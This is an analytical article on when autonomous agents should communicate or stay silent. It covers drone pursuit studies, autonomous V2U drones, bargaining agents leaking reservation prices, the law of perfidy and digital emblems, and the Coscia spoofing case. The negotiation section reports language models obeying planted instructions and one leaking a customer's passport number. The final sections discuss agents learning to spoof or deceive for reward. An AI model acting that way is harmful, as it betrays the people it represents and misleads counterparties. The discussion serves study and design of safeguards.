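| Every 10 steps | 26.4% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| Learned (HyAR) | 24.6% | 0.2% | 75.2% |
| Learned (P-DQN) | 39.6% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
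| Learned (SHADOW) | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

Silence kept the pursuer safe but usually let the evader escape. SHADOW did only slightly better than querying every 40 steps, and the published error margins cover only variation between test games, so another training run might have changed the gap. Querying at fixed intervals is a serious alternative, since Huang and Zhu had earlier found periodic queries optimal in a simpler game where the evader couldn't shoot.

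In the example games that La Gatta and colleagues describe, the SHADOW pursuer usually searched near its starting point first and queried if that failed. It then circled the evader's predicted position until it caught the evader or queried again. Its uncertainty about the evader's position tended to rise over the 20 steps before a query. It queried in 17% of steps on average, but the average gap between queries was 29 steps, which would suggest a rate of only about 3%. If both figures are right, it must have queried very often in some games and rarely in others.

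When neither drone could predict the other's movements, the pursuer won 47.2% of games and queried in 24% of steps. When only the pursuer could, it won 62% or 65.8% (the paper gives both figures) and queried in 15% of steps. When only the evader could, the pursuer won 17%. An agent that can predict its opponent well can query less often, but an opponent with a good model of the agent can make more use of each position it learns.

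The researchers also varied the shooting radius from 25 to 100 metres. As the radius grew, SHADOW queried less often and from farther away, and won fewer games. These changes were statistically clear but small. The radius explained about 3% of the variation in how often SHADOW queried and 7% in its distance at the last query. Two of the other learning methods didn't adjust their queries to the danger.

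SHADOW takes risks because its reward made a capture worth ten times as much as a pursuer. Counting only captures and losses, SHADOW does better than the cautious P-DQN as long as a pursuer is worth less than about 73% of a capture. An owner with expensive drones might prefer P-DQN, although it wins less often. The evader in this game shot automatically, but a real one might hold its fire to avoid revealing itself, or use the pursuer's position to prepare an ambush.

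### Ways of transmitting less

A drone can store its reports, compress them and send them all in a fraction of a second, which gives the enemy's direction finders less time to locate it. But the reports are older when they arrive, and nobody can ask a question during the transmission. A receiver that continuously records a wide band of frequencies may still catch the signal.

Under radio silence, a unit stops transmitting but can still listen. Headquarters can broadcast a new order or a recall without exposing the unit's position, but it won't know whether the message arrived. The unit also can't send a challenge to check that the order is fresh, so it must rely on a serial number or timestamp. An enemy may take silence as a warning, much as a buyer may take a seller's silence as bad news. If a unit reports every hour and stops the night before an attack, the enemy may guess why. The unit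 can hide the change by staying silent on ordinary days too, or by keeping up its usual traffic with empty messages.

A plan agreed in advance lets a team coordinate without transmitting. It can also give silence a meaning, as in "use the second bridge unless you hear from me by six". But the enemy can cause silence by jamming, as Ukrainian forces did to Russian drones in Operation Vivaldi. Jamming prevents a recall if the drones attack by default, and prevents an attack if they return by default, so the designer has to decide which failure would be worse. A plan also can't cover every situation, since ten events that may or may not happen can combine in 1,024 ways. And an enemy that captures a drone may be able to read the plan.

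A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video. The pilot can steer it or call off an attack without sending a radio signal that the enemy could locate or jam. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, the cable adds weight, reduces the payload and limits endurance. It can also lead the enemy back to the pilot. Russia and Ukraine both accepted these drawbacks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that they turned to fibre-optic drones after struggling to field drones with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025.

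### Drones that hear nothing

Some drones appear to have no link to an operator. The best-known example is Russia's V2U, a small attack drone that finds targets with an onboard camera and computer. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile network, while those intercepted that October and November had no modem or other external communication system.

Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) separately supports the first half of that account. It reports that Ukrainian military intelligence had found a router with a Ukrainian SIM card in the early version, which a pilot could fly by hand. The second half relies on Ukrainian examinations of recovered drones. CSIS doesn't say how many drones were examined, so the finding may not apply to every V2U. It concludes only that Russia has "likely"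 used a fully autonomous system in combat. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert writing in Salon, reports that former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine had also used a drone, in Crimea, that chose its own targets and had no radio link to a pilot.

An enemy can't jam the control link of such a drone or send it a forged order, but can still deceive it through its camera, for example with a decoy. CSIS infers from photographs that V2Us flying in a group may recognise each other by coloured markings on their wings, though it can't confirm this. If they do, the markings are messages too, and an enemy could copy them with paint.

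The drone's owner can't send it a message either, so nobody can call it back if a ceasefire begins or civilians enter the target area. McAuliffe writes that Russian officials define human control partly as the ability to alter or deactivate a weapon. Without a link, an operator can't do either after launch, so any control has to come from limits set beforehand.

In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly struck vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk. CSIS says the drones left their planned mission on their own, but the Long War Journal attributes that account to one Ukrainian expert and notes that the drones may have been programmed to treat civilian vehicles as targets, since soldiers often use them. The strike also came before the first reports of V2Us without modems, so it doesn't show what removing the link did. A recall might stop this kind of attack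 if someone was watching and wanted to stop it.

A drone could instead carry a receiver that accepts only a signed recall. The drone would transmit nothing, and jamming would block the recall without otherwise affecting the flight. A captured drone would hold only headquarters' public key, which the enemy couldn't use to forge recalls. A separate recall number for each flight would keep the enemy from reusing an old recall. The receiver would add some weight and cost, and a flaw in its software could still let the enemy break into the drone's systems.

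### What a bargaining agent gives away

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go as high as $1,000. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller who learned it could charge close to $1,000.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how often language models disclosed such figures. The models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated person against a scripted opponent. If the agent revealed its limit, the opponent offered exactly that and made no further concessions. If the agent revealed a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness to settle, the opponent conceded at most half of the surplus.

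In one test, an internet provider offered a customer a credit of $140. Her agent, a Gemma 4 model, asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. It got $145. Suppose the provider would have gone up to $185, so that there was $40 to bargain over:

| What the agent reveals | Credit it gets |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it captures 70% of the surplus | $173 |
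| That she has a deadline | At most $165 |
| Her limit | $145 |

A careful rule-based agent captured an average of 70% in Liu's tests. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced that to zero.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. All but one revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than it, so a model that obeys a limit may still reveal it. When the opponent's messages contained planted instructions, the models followed them in 5% to 57% of tests. One model sent a customer's passport number and address in reply to a fake compliance check.

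Liu's opponent is a worst case because it always exploits what it learns, which real models often fail to do. *Used Car Salesbots?* found that the better-informed side got the worse deal, and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents worked out what their partners valued, yet the final price depended mostly on the first price proposed. A leak may therefore do little harm against a typical model today. But an agent rarely knows whether its opponent is typical, and training an opponent for profit strongly rewards learning to use leaked information.

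Liu tested a program that checked the agent's binding actions, but only on one model. The program stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't stop disclosures, because it didn't read the messages. One untested remedy would be to keep the limit out of the model's input and have a separate program answer yes or no to each offer. The model couldn't reveal a number it had never seen, but planning its concessions would be harder.

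An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) shows that the other side can infer the limit from the agent's offers, its concessions and how fast it replies. Suppose a buyer bids 60, then 80, then 90. Each raise is half the previous one, so the remaining raises (5, 2.5 and so on) add up to 10, and a seller who spots the pattern can work out that the limit is 100. The paper proposes adding randomness to the agent's behaviour. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this made the other side's guesses 43% to 50% less accurate, and 90.4% of the negotiations still ended in a deal. The simulations used the paper's own model of bargaining, so the method may work less well against real opponents.

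Total secrecy can also make agents miss good trades, because they know nothing about each other. Erdogan and colleagues had agents exchange two kinds of goods and told each agent either which kind the other valued more or the other's exact values. Exact values reduced GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 98% to 91% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, giving agents exact values instead of rankings lowered Claude Opus 5.5's share from 95% to 64%, as agents held out for better prices and trades fell through. The experimenters informed both sides at once, so these figures don't measure what an agent loses when only it reveals its values, but they suggest that a ranking is often enough to find a good trade.

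### Cutting communication on purpose

Sometimes an agent gains by being unable to receive messages. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two parachutists who have landed far apart and must meet. If one radios his position and adds that his receiver is broken, the other cannot argue and has to do all the walking.

A seller can use the same tactic. Suppose it would accept as little as 60 and knows the buyer would pay up to 100. It offers the goods at 95, says the offer expires at noon and goes offline. The buyer gains 5 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it should accept. If the seller had stayed online, the buyer could have bargained, and an even split would have set the price at 80. The tactic works only if the offer arrives and the buyer believes the seller is unreachable. If the buyer has also sent a final offer of 65 and gone offline, there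 is no deal.

However, an agent that can't hear replies can't find out that it has made a mistake. Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is between 60 and 100, with every value equally likely. Its best fixed price is then 80, which half of buyers accept, so it gains 10 on average. It would gain the same average amount by staying online and splitting the surplus evenly with every buyer. Cutting communication therefore gains the seller nothing here, and it halves the buyer's average gain from 10 to 5. The tactic helps the seller only when it is fairly sure of the buyer's limit.

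A weapon that nobody can recall may deter an attack, because the enemy knows that pleas and threats won't stop it. But its owner can't stop it either if a false radar reading launches it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages had taken hours to arrive. An agent can sometimes keep part of the benefit of ignoring messages by refusing to discuss one subject while staying open to corrections on others. A seller might ignore counteroffers but still accept a notice that it had listed the wrong quantity. The buyer would then have a reason to disguise a counteroffer as a correction.

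### Comparing coordination value with exposure cost

An agent should transmit only when the expected benefit of a message is greater than the expected cost of exposure:

p × V > q × L

Here p is the chance that the message arrives in time and changes what the receiver does, and V is the team's gain from that change. Likewise, q is the chance that the enemy learns something new, and L is the team's loss if it does.

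Suppose a mission is worth 100 and a drone discovers that a road is blocked. A full report would raise a teammate's chance of success from 50% to 70%, so V is 20. If p is 90%, the report is worth 18. If there is a 30% chance that the transmission reveals the drone, and this would cost the team 50, exposure costs 15. The report passes the test, but the drone should also consider its other options:

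| Option | p × V | q × L | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report now | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 3 |
| Full report later, from behind a hill | 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 9.4 |
| Short signal now: "road blocked" | 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 11 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short signal is best, although it tells the teammate less.

The drone has to recalculate before each message. Ten short signals, each with an independent 5% chance of revealing the drone, have a 40% chance of revealing it at least once. If the enemy already knows where the drone is, another message may reveal little until the drone moves.

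La Gatta and colleagues propose a related measure, the pursuer's average payoff divided by its number of queries. It was about 42 when both drones could predict each other, with a capture worth 1,000. It estimates the largest penalty per query at which the chase would still be worthwhile. Because the measure is an average, the pursuer can't use it to decide whether to make the next query, which may be worth much more than 42 after a long silence and almost nothing a second after the last one.

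In bargaining, the opponent is the intended receiver, so q is close to 1 for anything the opponent doesn't already know. Suppose again that a buyer has a limit of 100 and a seller has a limit of 60, and that they have an 80% chance of agreeing on an even split if the buyer reveals nothing. Silence is then worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 to the buyer. Revealing its limit might raise the chance of a deal to 95% but reduce the buyer's gain to 5, which is worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. Saying that it cares more about fast delivery than about price might raise the chance to 90% without changing the split, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the buyer should reveal that preference but not its limit.

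## What the law lets an agent falsify

An agent's most profitable message may be illegal. The law allows some deception. An army may build dummy tanks, and a seller may pretend to be less eager than it is. But the law forbids faking some messages that people need to be able to believe, such as a white flag, a red cross, an order on an exchange or a claim that a car has new brakes.

Anyone can easily raise a white flag, and enemies have little reason to believe messages that are so easy to fake. If nobody punished fake surrenders, a soldier who really wanted to surrender would have no believable way to show it. Both armies would be worse off, since either may have soldiers who need to surrender. Punishment gives a deceiver more to lose by raising the flag than an honest soldier has, much as a warrant gives a dishonest seller more to lose by making a claim than an honest one.

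### Ruses and perfidy

The main rules on deception in war are in Articles 37 to 39 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Article 37 permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule of war or abusing the enemy's trust in legal protection. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Military manuals have long treated false orders and the use of enemy passwords as ruses. An army therefore has to rely on authentication, not the law, to protect its machines from forged commands.

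Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, "with intent to betray that confidence", according to the treaty text reproduced by Case Matrix Network, a collection of legal materials on war crimes. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. For the war crime, someone must be killed or wounded; capture alone is not enough. The United States, which never ratified the protocol, also takes a narrower view of the prohibition. According to CCDCOE, the US military's manual suggests that inviting such trust in order to capture enemy personnel may be lawful.

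Articles 38 and 39 protect particular signs. Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross and the other emblems and signals in the Conventions, and deliberate misuse of the flag of truce. Article 39 prohibits using neutral countries' uniforms and insignia, and using the enemy's during an attack or to help a military operation. An army that painted its attack drones with the enemy's national markings would break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers informal recognition marks, such as the coloured wing markings that Russian V2U drones may use.

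The following cases show where the limits fall:

- **A decoy tank.** This is lawful, because the enemy thinks it has found a target and not something it must spare. Its position still matters. ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the official text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, requires armies to site medical units, where possible, so that attacks on military targets don't endanger them. A decoy beside a hospital would draw fire towards it.
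- **A feigned surrender.** Soldiers who raise a white flag and then shoot the troops who come to collect them commit perfidy. If they use the flag only to escape, Article 37 doesn't apply because they haven't killed, injured or captured anyone, but they have still misused the flag. The fake radio call at Pokrovsk, by contrast, was probably a ruse. It invited the Russians to investigate a trench and didn't claim any legal protection. A fake call from wounded men offering to surrender, made to lure their captors into an ambush, would be perfidy.
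- **A false medical signal.** Suppose an ammunition drone flashes the blue light reserved for medical aircraft. Article 18 prohibits using such signals for any purpose except to identify medical units and transports, so the drone breaks the law even if it harms nobody. If its operator uses the light to get close enough to kill, that is also perfidy.

A medical signal that is true at takeoff can become false during the flight. Article 28 prohibits medical aircraft from collecting or transmitting intelligence, though they may carry equipment for navigation and communication. An army would be misusing the protected status of a drone carrying blood to a field hospital if the army's data-fusion system automatically searched the drone's navigation video for enemy vehicles.

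*Law-of-War Perfidy* argues that states have steadily narrowed a principle that soldiers once understood broadly, until it suits lawyers and courts better than combatants. The narrow definition is also hard for a machine to apply, because the machine can't know before it sends a signal whether anyone will die as a result. A rule that reserves the signal for honest use is easier to follow.

### Recognising surrender and protected status

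Soldiers may also signal surrender to armed machines. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, stops fighting and doesn't try to escape. A remote pilot may recognise raised hands on a video feed, but a drone trained only to find vehicles and people may not. Soldiers who expect the drone to attack them even if they surrender have less reason to stop fighting.

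A cryptographic key could prove which army a soldier belongs to, but not that the soldier has surrendered. The machine has to judge that from what the person does, such as dropping a weapon and staying in the open. When it is unsure, it needs a way to hold its fire or ask a human, though a drone without a communication link can't ask.

Medical units are easier to mark, but an armed agent can't treat a missing mark as evidence of a legitimate target. Under Article 12, the warring sides should tell each other where their medical units are, but the units keep their protection even if nobody does. The agent therefore can't reason like a buyer, who can fairly assume the worst when a seller stays silent about quality.

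An agent also may not attack a marked hospital just because it suspects the hospital of hiding soldiers. Under Article 13, a civilian medical unit used for acts harmful to the enemy loses its protection only after it has ignored a warning that gave it, where appropriate, a reasonable time to respond. The attacking force therefore needs a way to deliver the warning and wait.

### The digital emblem

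Someone attacking a hospital's servers can't recognise them by the red cross on its roof. Since 2020 the ICRC has worked with research institutions on a digital emblem that would identify such systems. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* describes the prototype, developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, as a digital signature that certifies infrastructure belonging to medical services and Red Cross organisations. In *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), who advise the ICRC, stress that the emblem is not a cybersecurity tool. It marks a system as legally protected but doesn't keep attackers out.

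The technical standards are the task of a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's common protocols. In its working draft, *Digital Emblems*, Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) set out several requirements for emblems used in war:

- An attacker must be able to verify that the emblem is genuine and belongs to the system it marks. Otherwise, armies could put copies on military servers.
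- The system's owner must not be able to detect this check. If it could, the owner could use the emblem as an alarm, and attackers would avoid checking. The soldiers at Pokrovsk revealed their position by checking a false report.
- States and other competent authorities must be able to authorise emblems without a central body that controls them all.
- The owner must be able to remove the emblem without leaving evidence that it was ever there, because a visible emblem may attract attackers as well as deter them.

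These requirements partly conflict with the need for evidence after an attack. Fainchtein and colleagues describe three levels of proof: that the emblem was available at the time, that the attacker retrieved it, and that the attacker verified it. If the hospital could prove that an attacker had retrieved the emblem, the check would no longer be undetectable. The attacker could keep its own record, but would have little reason to produce one showing it knew the target was protected.

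The emblem is still far from general use. Several national Red Cross societies have tested the prototype, and in July 2026 the ICRC began a second phase of development that Swissinfo expects to take several years. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reported at the time that no digital emblem had legal recognition and that the ICRC still had to decide who would certify humanitarian organisations. The standards work is also behind schedule. The IETF group must finish the requirements before the architecture and the protocol, and had planned its final review of them for November 2025. In July 2026 the requirements were still a draft, and the only document the group had adopted, according to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*. The ICRC presented the project that November at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, as *The Digital Emblem* (2026)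 reports.

States must then add the emblem to the law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. Even a finished emblem would be of little use to a drone with only a camera, because the current design identifies systems by their internet domain names. A valid signature also wouldn't prove that a hospital's server was free of military data. States would have to investigate and punish such abuse, as they do when someone misuses a painted cross.

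### False orders and the Coscia case

Markets depend on people believing that the orders they see are real. The US law against order spoofing defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017), Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under it. A jury found him guilty in 2015, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

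The court's opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), describes how Coscia's software worked. In one instance, it offered to sell five copper contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand look strong, and the five contracts sold. Next it bid for five contracts at 32750, placed sell orders for 184 contracts to make supply look plentiful, bought the five and cancelled the sell orders. All this took about two thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

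Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them while they were open. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court replied that the legal question turns on the trader's intention when placing the order. A stop-loss order sells a security once it reaches a set price. It may never trade, but its owner wants it to trade if the security reaches that price, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade.

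The prosecution had to prove this from indirect evidence. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". The software cancelled large orders after a few milliseconds, when they began to fill, or once the small order was complete. On the Chicago exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones did.

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it expressly covers algorithmic trading. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader intended to mislead anyone, but the trader can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A separate EU directive makes criminal penalties mandatory only for serious, intentional cases. Spreading false information, such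 as a fabricated news story, violates Article 12 if the person spreading it knew, or ought to have known, that it was false.

### Bluffing and fraud

The law allows more deception in bargaining. In the United States, fraud generally requires a false statement about a material fact, made knowingly or recklessly, that the other side reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result. Courts and negotiators usually expect people to hide the worst terms they would accept. In *United States v. Weimert* (2016), the court that later heard Coscia's appeal overturned the fraud conviction of a bank executive who had misled the parties to a sale about each other's negotiating positions.

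A claim about the outside world is riskier. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly invented a rival offer to obtain a higher rent. For a selling agent with a reservation price of 60, the distinction looks roughly like this:

| What the seller says | Likely treatment under US law |
|---|---|
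| "I won't go below 80" | Usually a tolerated bluff |
| "This is a great deal" | Usually sales talk that nobody should rely on |
| "Another buyer has offered 90", when nobody has | May be fraud |
| "Another buyer has offered 90", when the offer was for a larger shipment | May be fraud, because a half-truth can mislead |
| "The brakes are new", when they are old | Fraud if the seller knows and the buyer relies on it |

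In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that a material lie used to obtain a contract can be federal fraud even if the liar didn't mean to cause the victim a financial loss. The contractor in that case had won painting work by falsely promising to use a disadvantaged supplier.

Consumer law is stricter and depends less on the seller's state of mind. US regulators can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, even if the seller didn't mean to deceive. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also covers accurate information presented in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer and change their decision. This matters for language models, which often mislead with vague or selectively true statements. Both laws were written with human readers in mind, so it is less certain how they apply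 to text aimed only at a shopping agent, such as fake system instructions.

### When nobody intended the deception

A trained agent may spoof or mislead because this earned more reward, even if nobody asked it to. Cartea and colleagues found that learning algorithms can come to manipulate an order book this way. Much of the evidence that convicted Coscia would then be missing:

| Evidence | Coscia | An agent that learned to spoof |
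|---|---|---|
| Instructions | He asked for a decoy | The owner may have asked only for profit |
| Design | Written rules cancelled the large orders | The behaviour is in the trained policy, which is hard to read |
| Trading record | Small orders traded far more often than large ones | The record could look the same |

One answer is to look at what the people responsible knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made by software, Singapore's highest court examined the programmer's knowledge. The program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so the programmer's knowledge was a reasonable guide to what it would do. That knowledge is a poorer guide when an agent has learned its own strategy. The test works better once the owner has seen a trading record like Coscia's and left the agent running, but it also gives owners a reason not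 to check the record. Under 2013 US guidance, spoofing requires more than recklessness, although a separate US rule against market manipulation covers reckless deception.

Another approach is to judge the agent's design. In 2024 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed treating AI systems as risky agents without intentions and holding the people behind them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. A court could ask what the developer rewarded, whether it tested for deception and whether anyone monitored the results. These standards seem to suit bargaining agents, because experiments have shown that training for profit can make them less honest, so a developer can foresee the risk. But it is hard to decide how much testing is reasonable when methods change every few months.

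Under strict liability, the deployer pays for the harm even if it took care. A victim needs to prove only the deception and the loss, and the deployer can't benefit from ignorance. But a careful firm pays as much as a careless one for the same harm, and some firms may avoid useful agents altogether. As with a seller's stake, the payment must also be larger when victims detect few of the deceptions.

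Recent legislation combines these approaches without settling the question:

- Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective "or the effect" of seriously distorting people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines recognise that a system can learn such techniques without anyone intending it. The Act excludes military systems.
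- A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't make them automatically liable, and they can still dispute causation or foreseeability.
- In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, do cover software without requiring proof of fault. But they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help a buyer whose only loss was paying too much.

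The same problem arises in war. Suppose a drone learns that enemies shoot at it less when it flashes blue, and nobody notices that it is copying a medical signal. This may not be perfidy, because nobody intended to betray the enemy's trust, and it would be hard to convict a commander of a war crime. The state using the drone would still have broken the rule that reserves the signal for medical use. This is a strong reason to keep such rules alongside the ban on perfidy.

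### Building the limits into an agent

A designer shouldn't rely on a penalty in the reward to keep an agent from misusing protected signals. Suppose a pursuing drone earns 1,000 for catching its target and loses 200 for showing a false medical signal. If the signal raises the drone's chance of success from 60% to 90%, its average reward rises from 600 to 700 even after the penalty, so training will favour the signal. A larger penalty would help here, but the reward for a more valuable mission could outweigh that penalty too.

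Making the signal unavailable to the agent is safer. A combat drone can carry a transmitter that can't use medical frequencies or codes, while the medical service keeps the keys for real medical transports. The block also has to cover close imitations and requests for other agents to send the signal. Otherwise, the agent may discover that a similar light works just as well. A selling agent needs a similar check that compares its factual claims with the owner's records before the agent sends them. If there is no record of a rival bid, the agent can't mention one, even if doing so would earn more.

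A trading firm can't block cancellations, because honest traders cancel most of their orders. It can forbid its agent from placing orders that the agent would cancel as soon as they began to fill, and it can compare how often the agent's large and small orders trade. It could also make the agent leave every order open for at least a second. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open that long, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. With the delay, a false order might trade before the agent could cancel it, but an honest agent would also lose money when prices moved suddenly.

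Firms and armies also need logs of what the agent sent, what it knew at the time and which version of the software was running. EU rules already require high-frequency trading firms to keep chronological records of their orders, including cancellations. For a trained agent, the log should include the reward it was trained on and the results of honesty tests, since these are the closest equivalent to Coscia's instructions to his programmer. A military drone can encrypt its log with headquarters' public key so an enemy who captures the drone can't read it.
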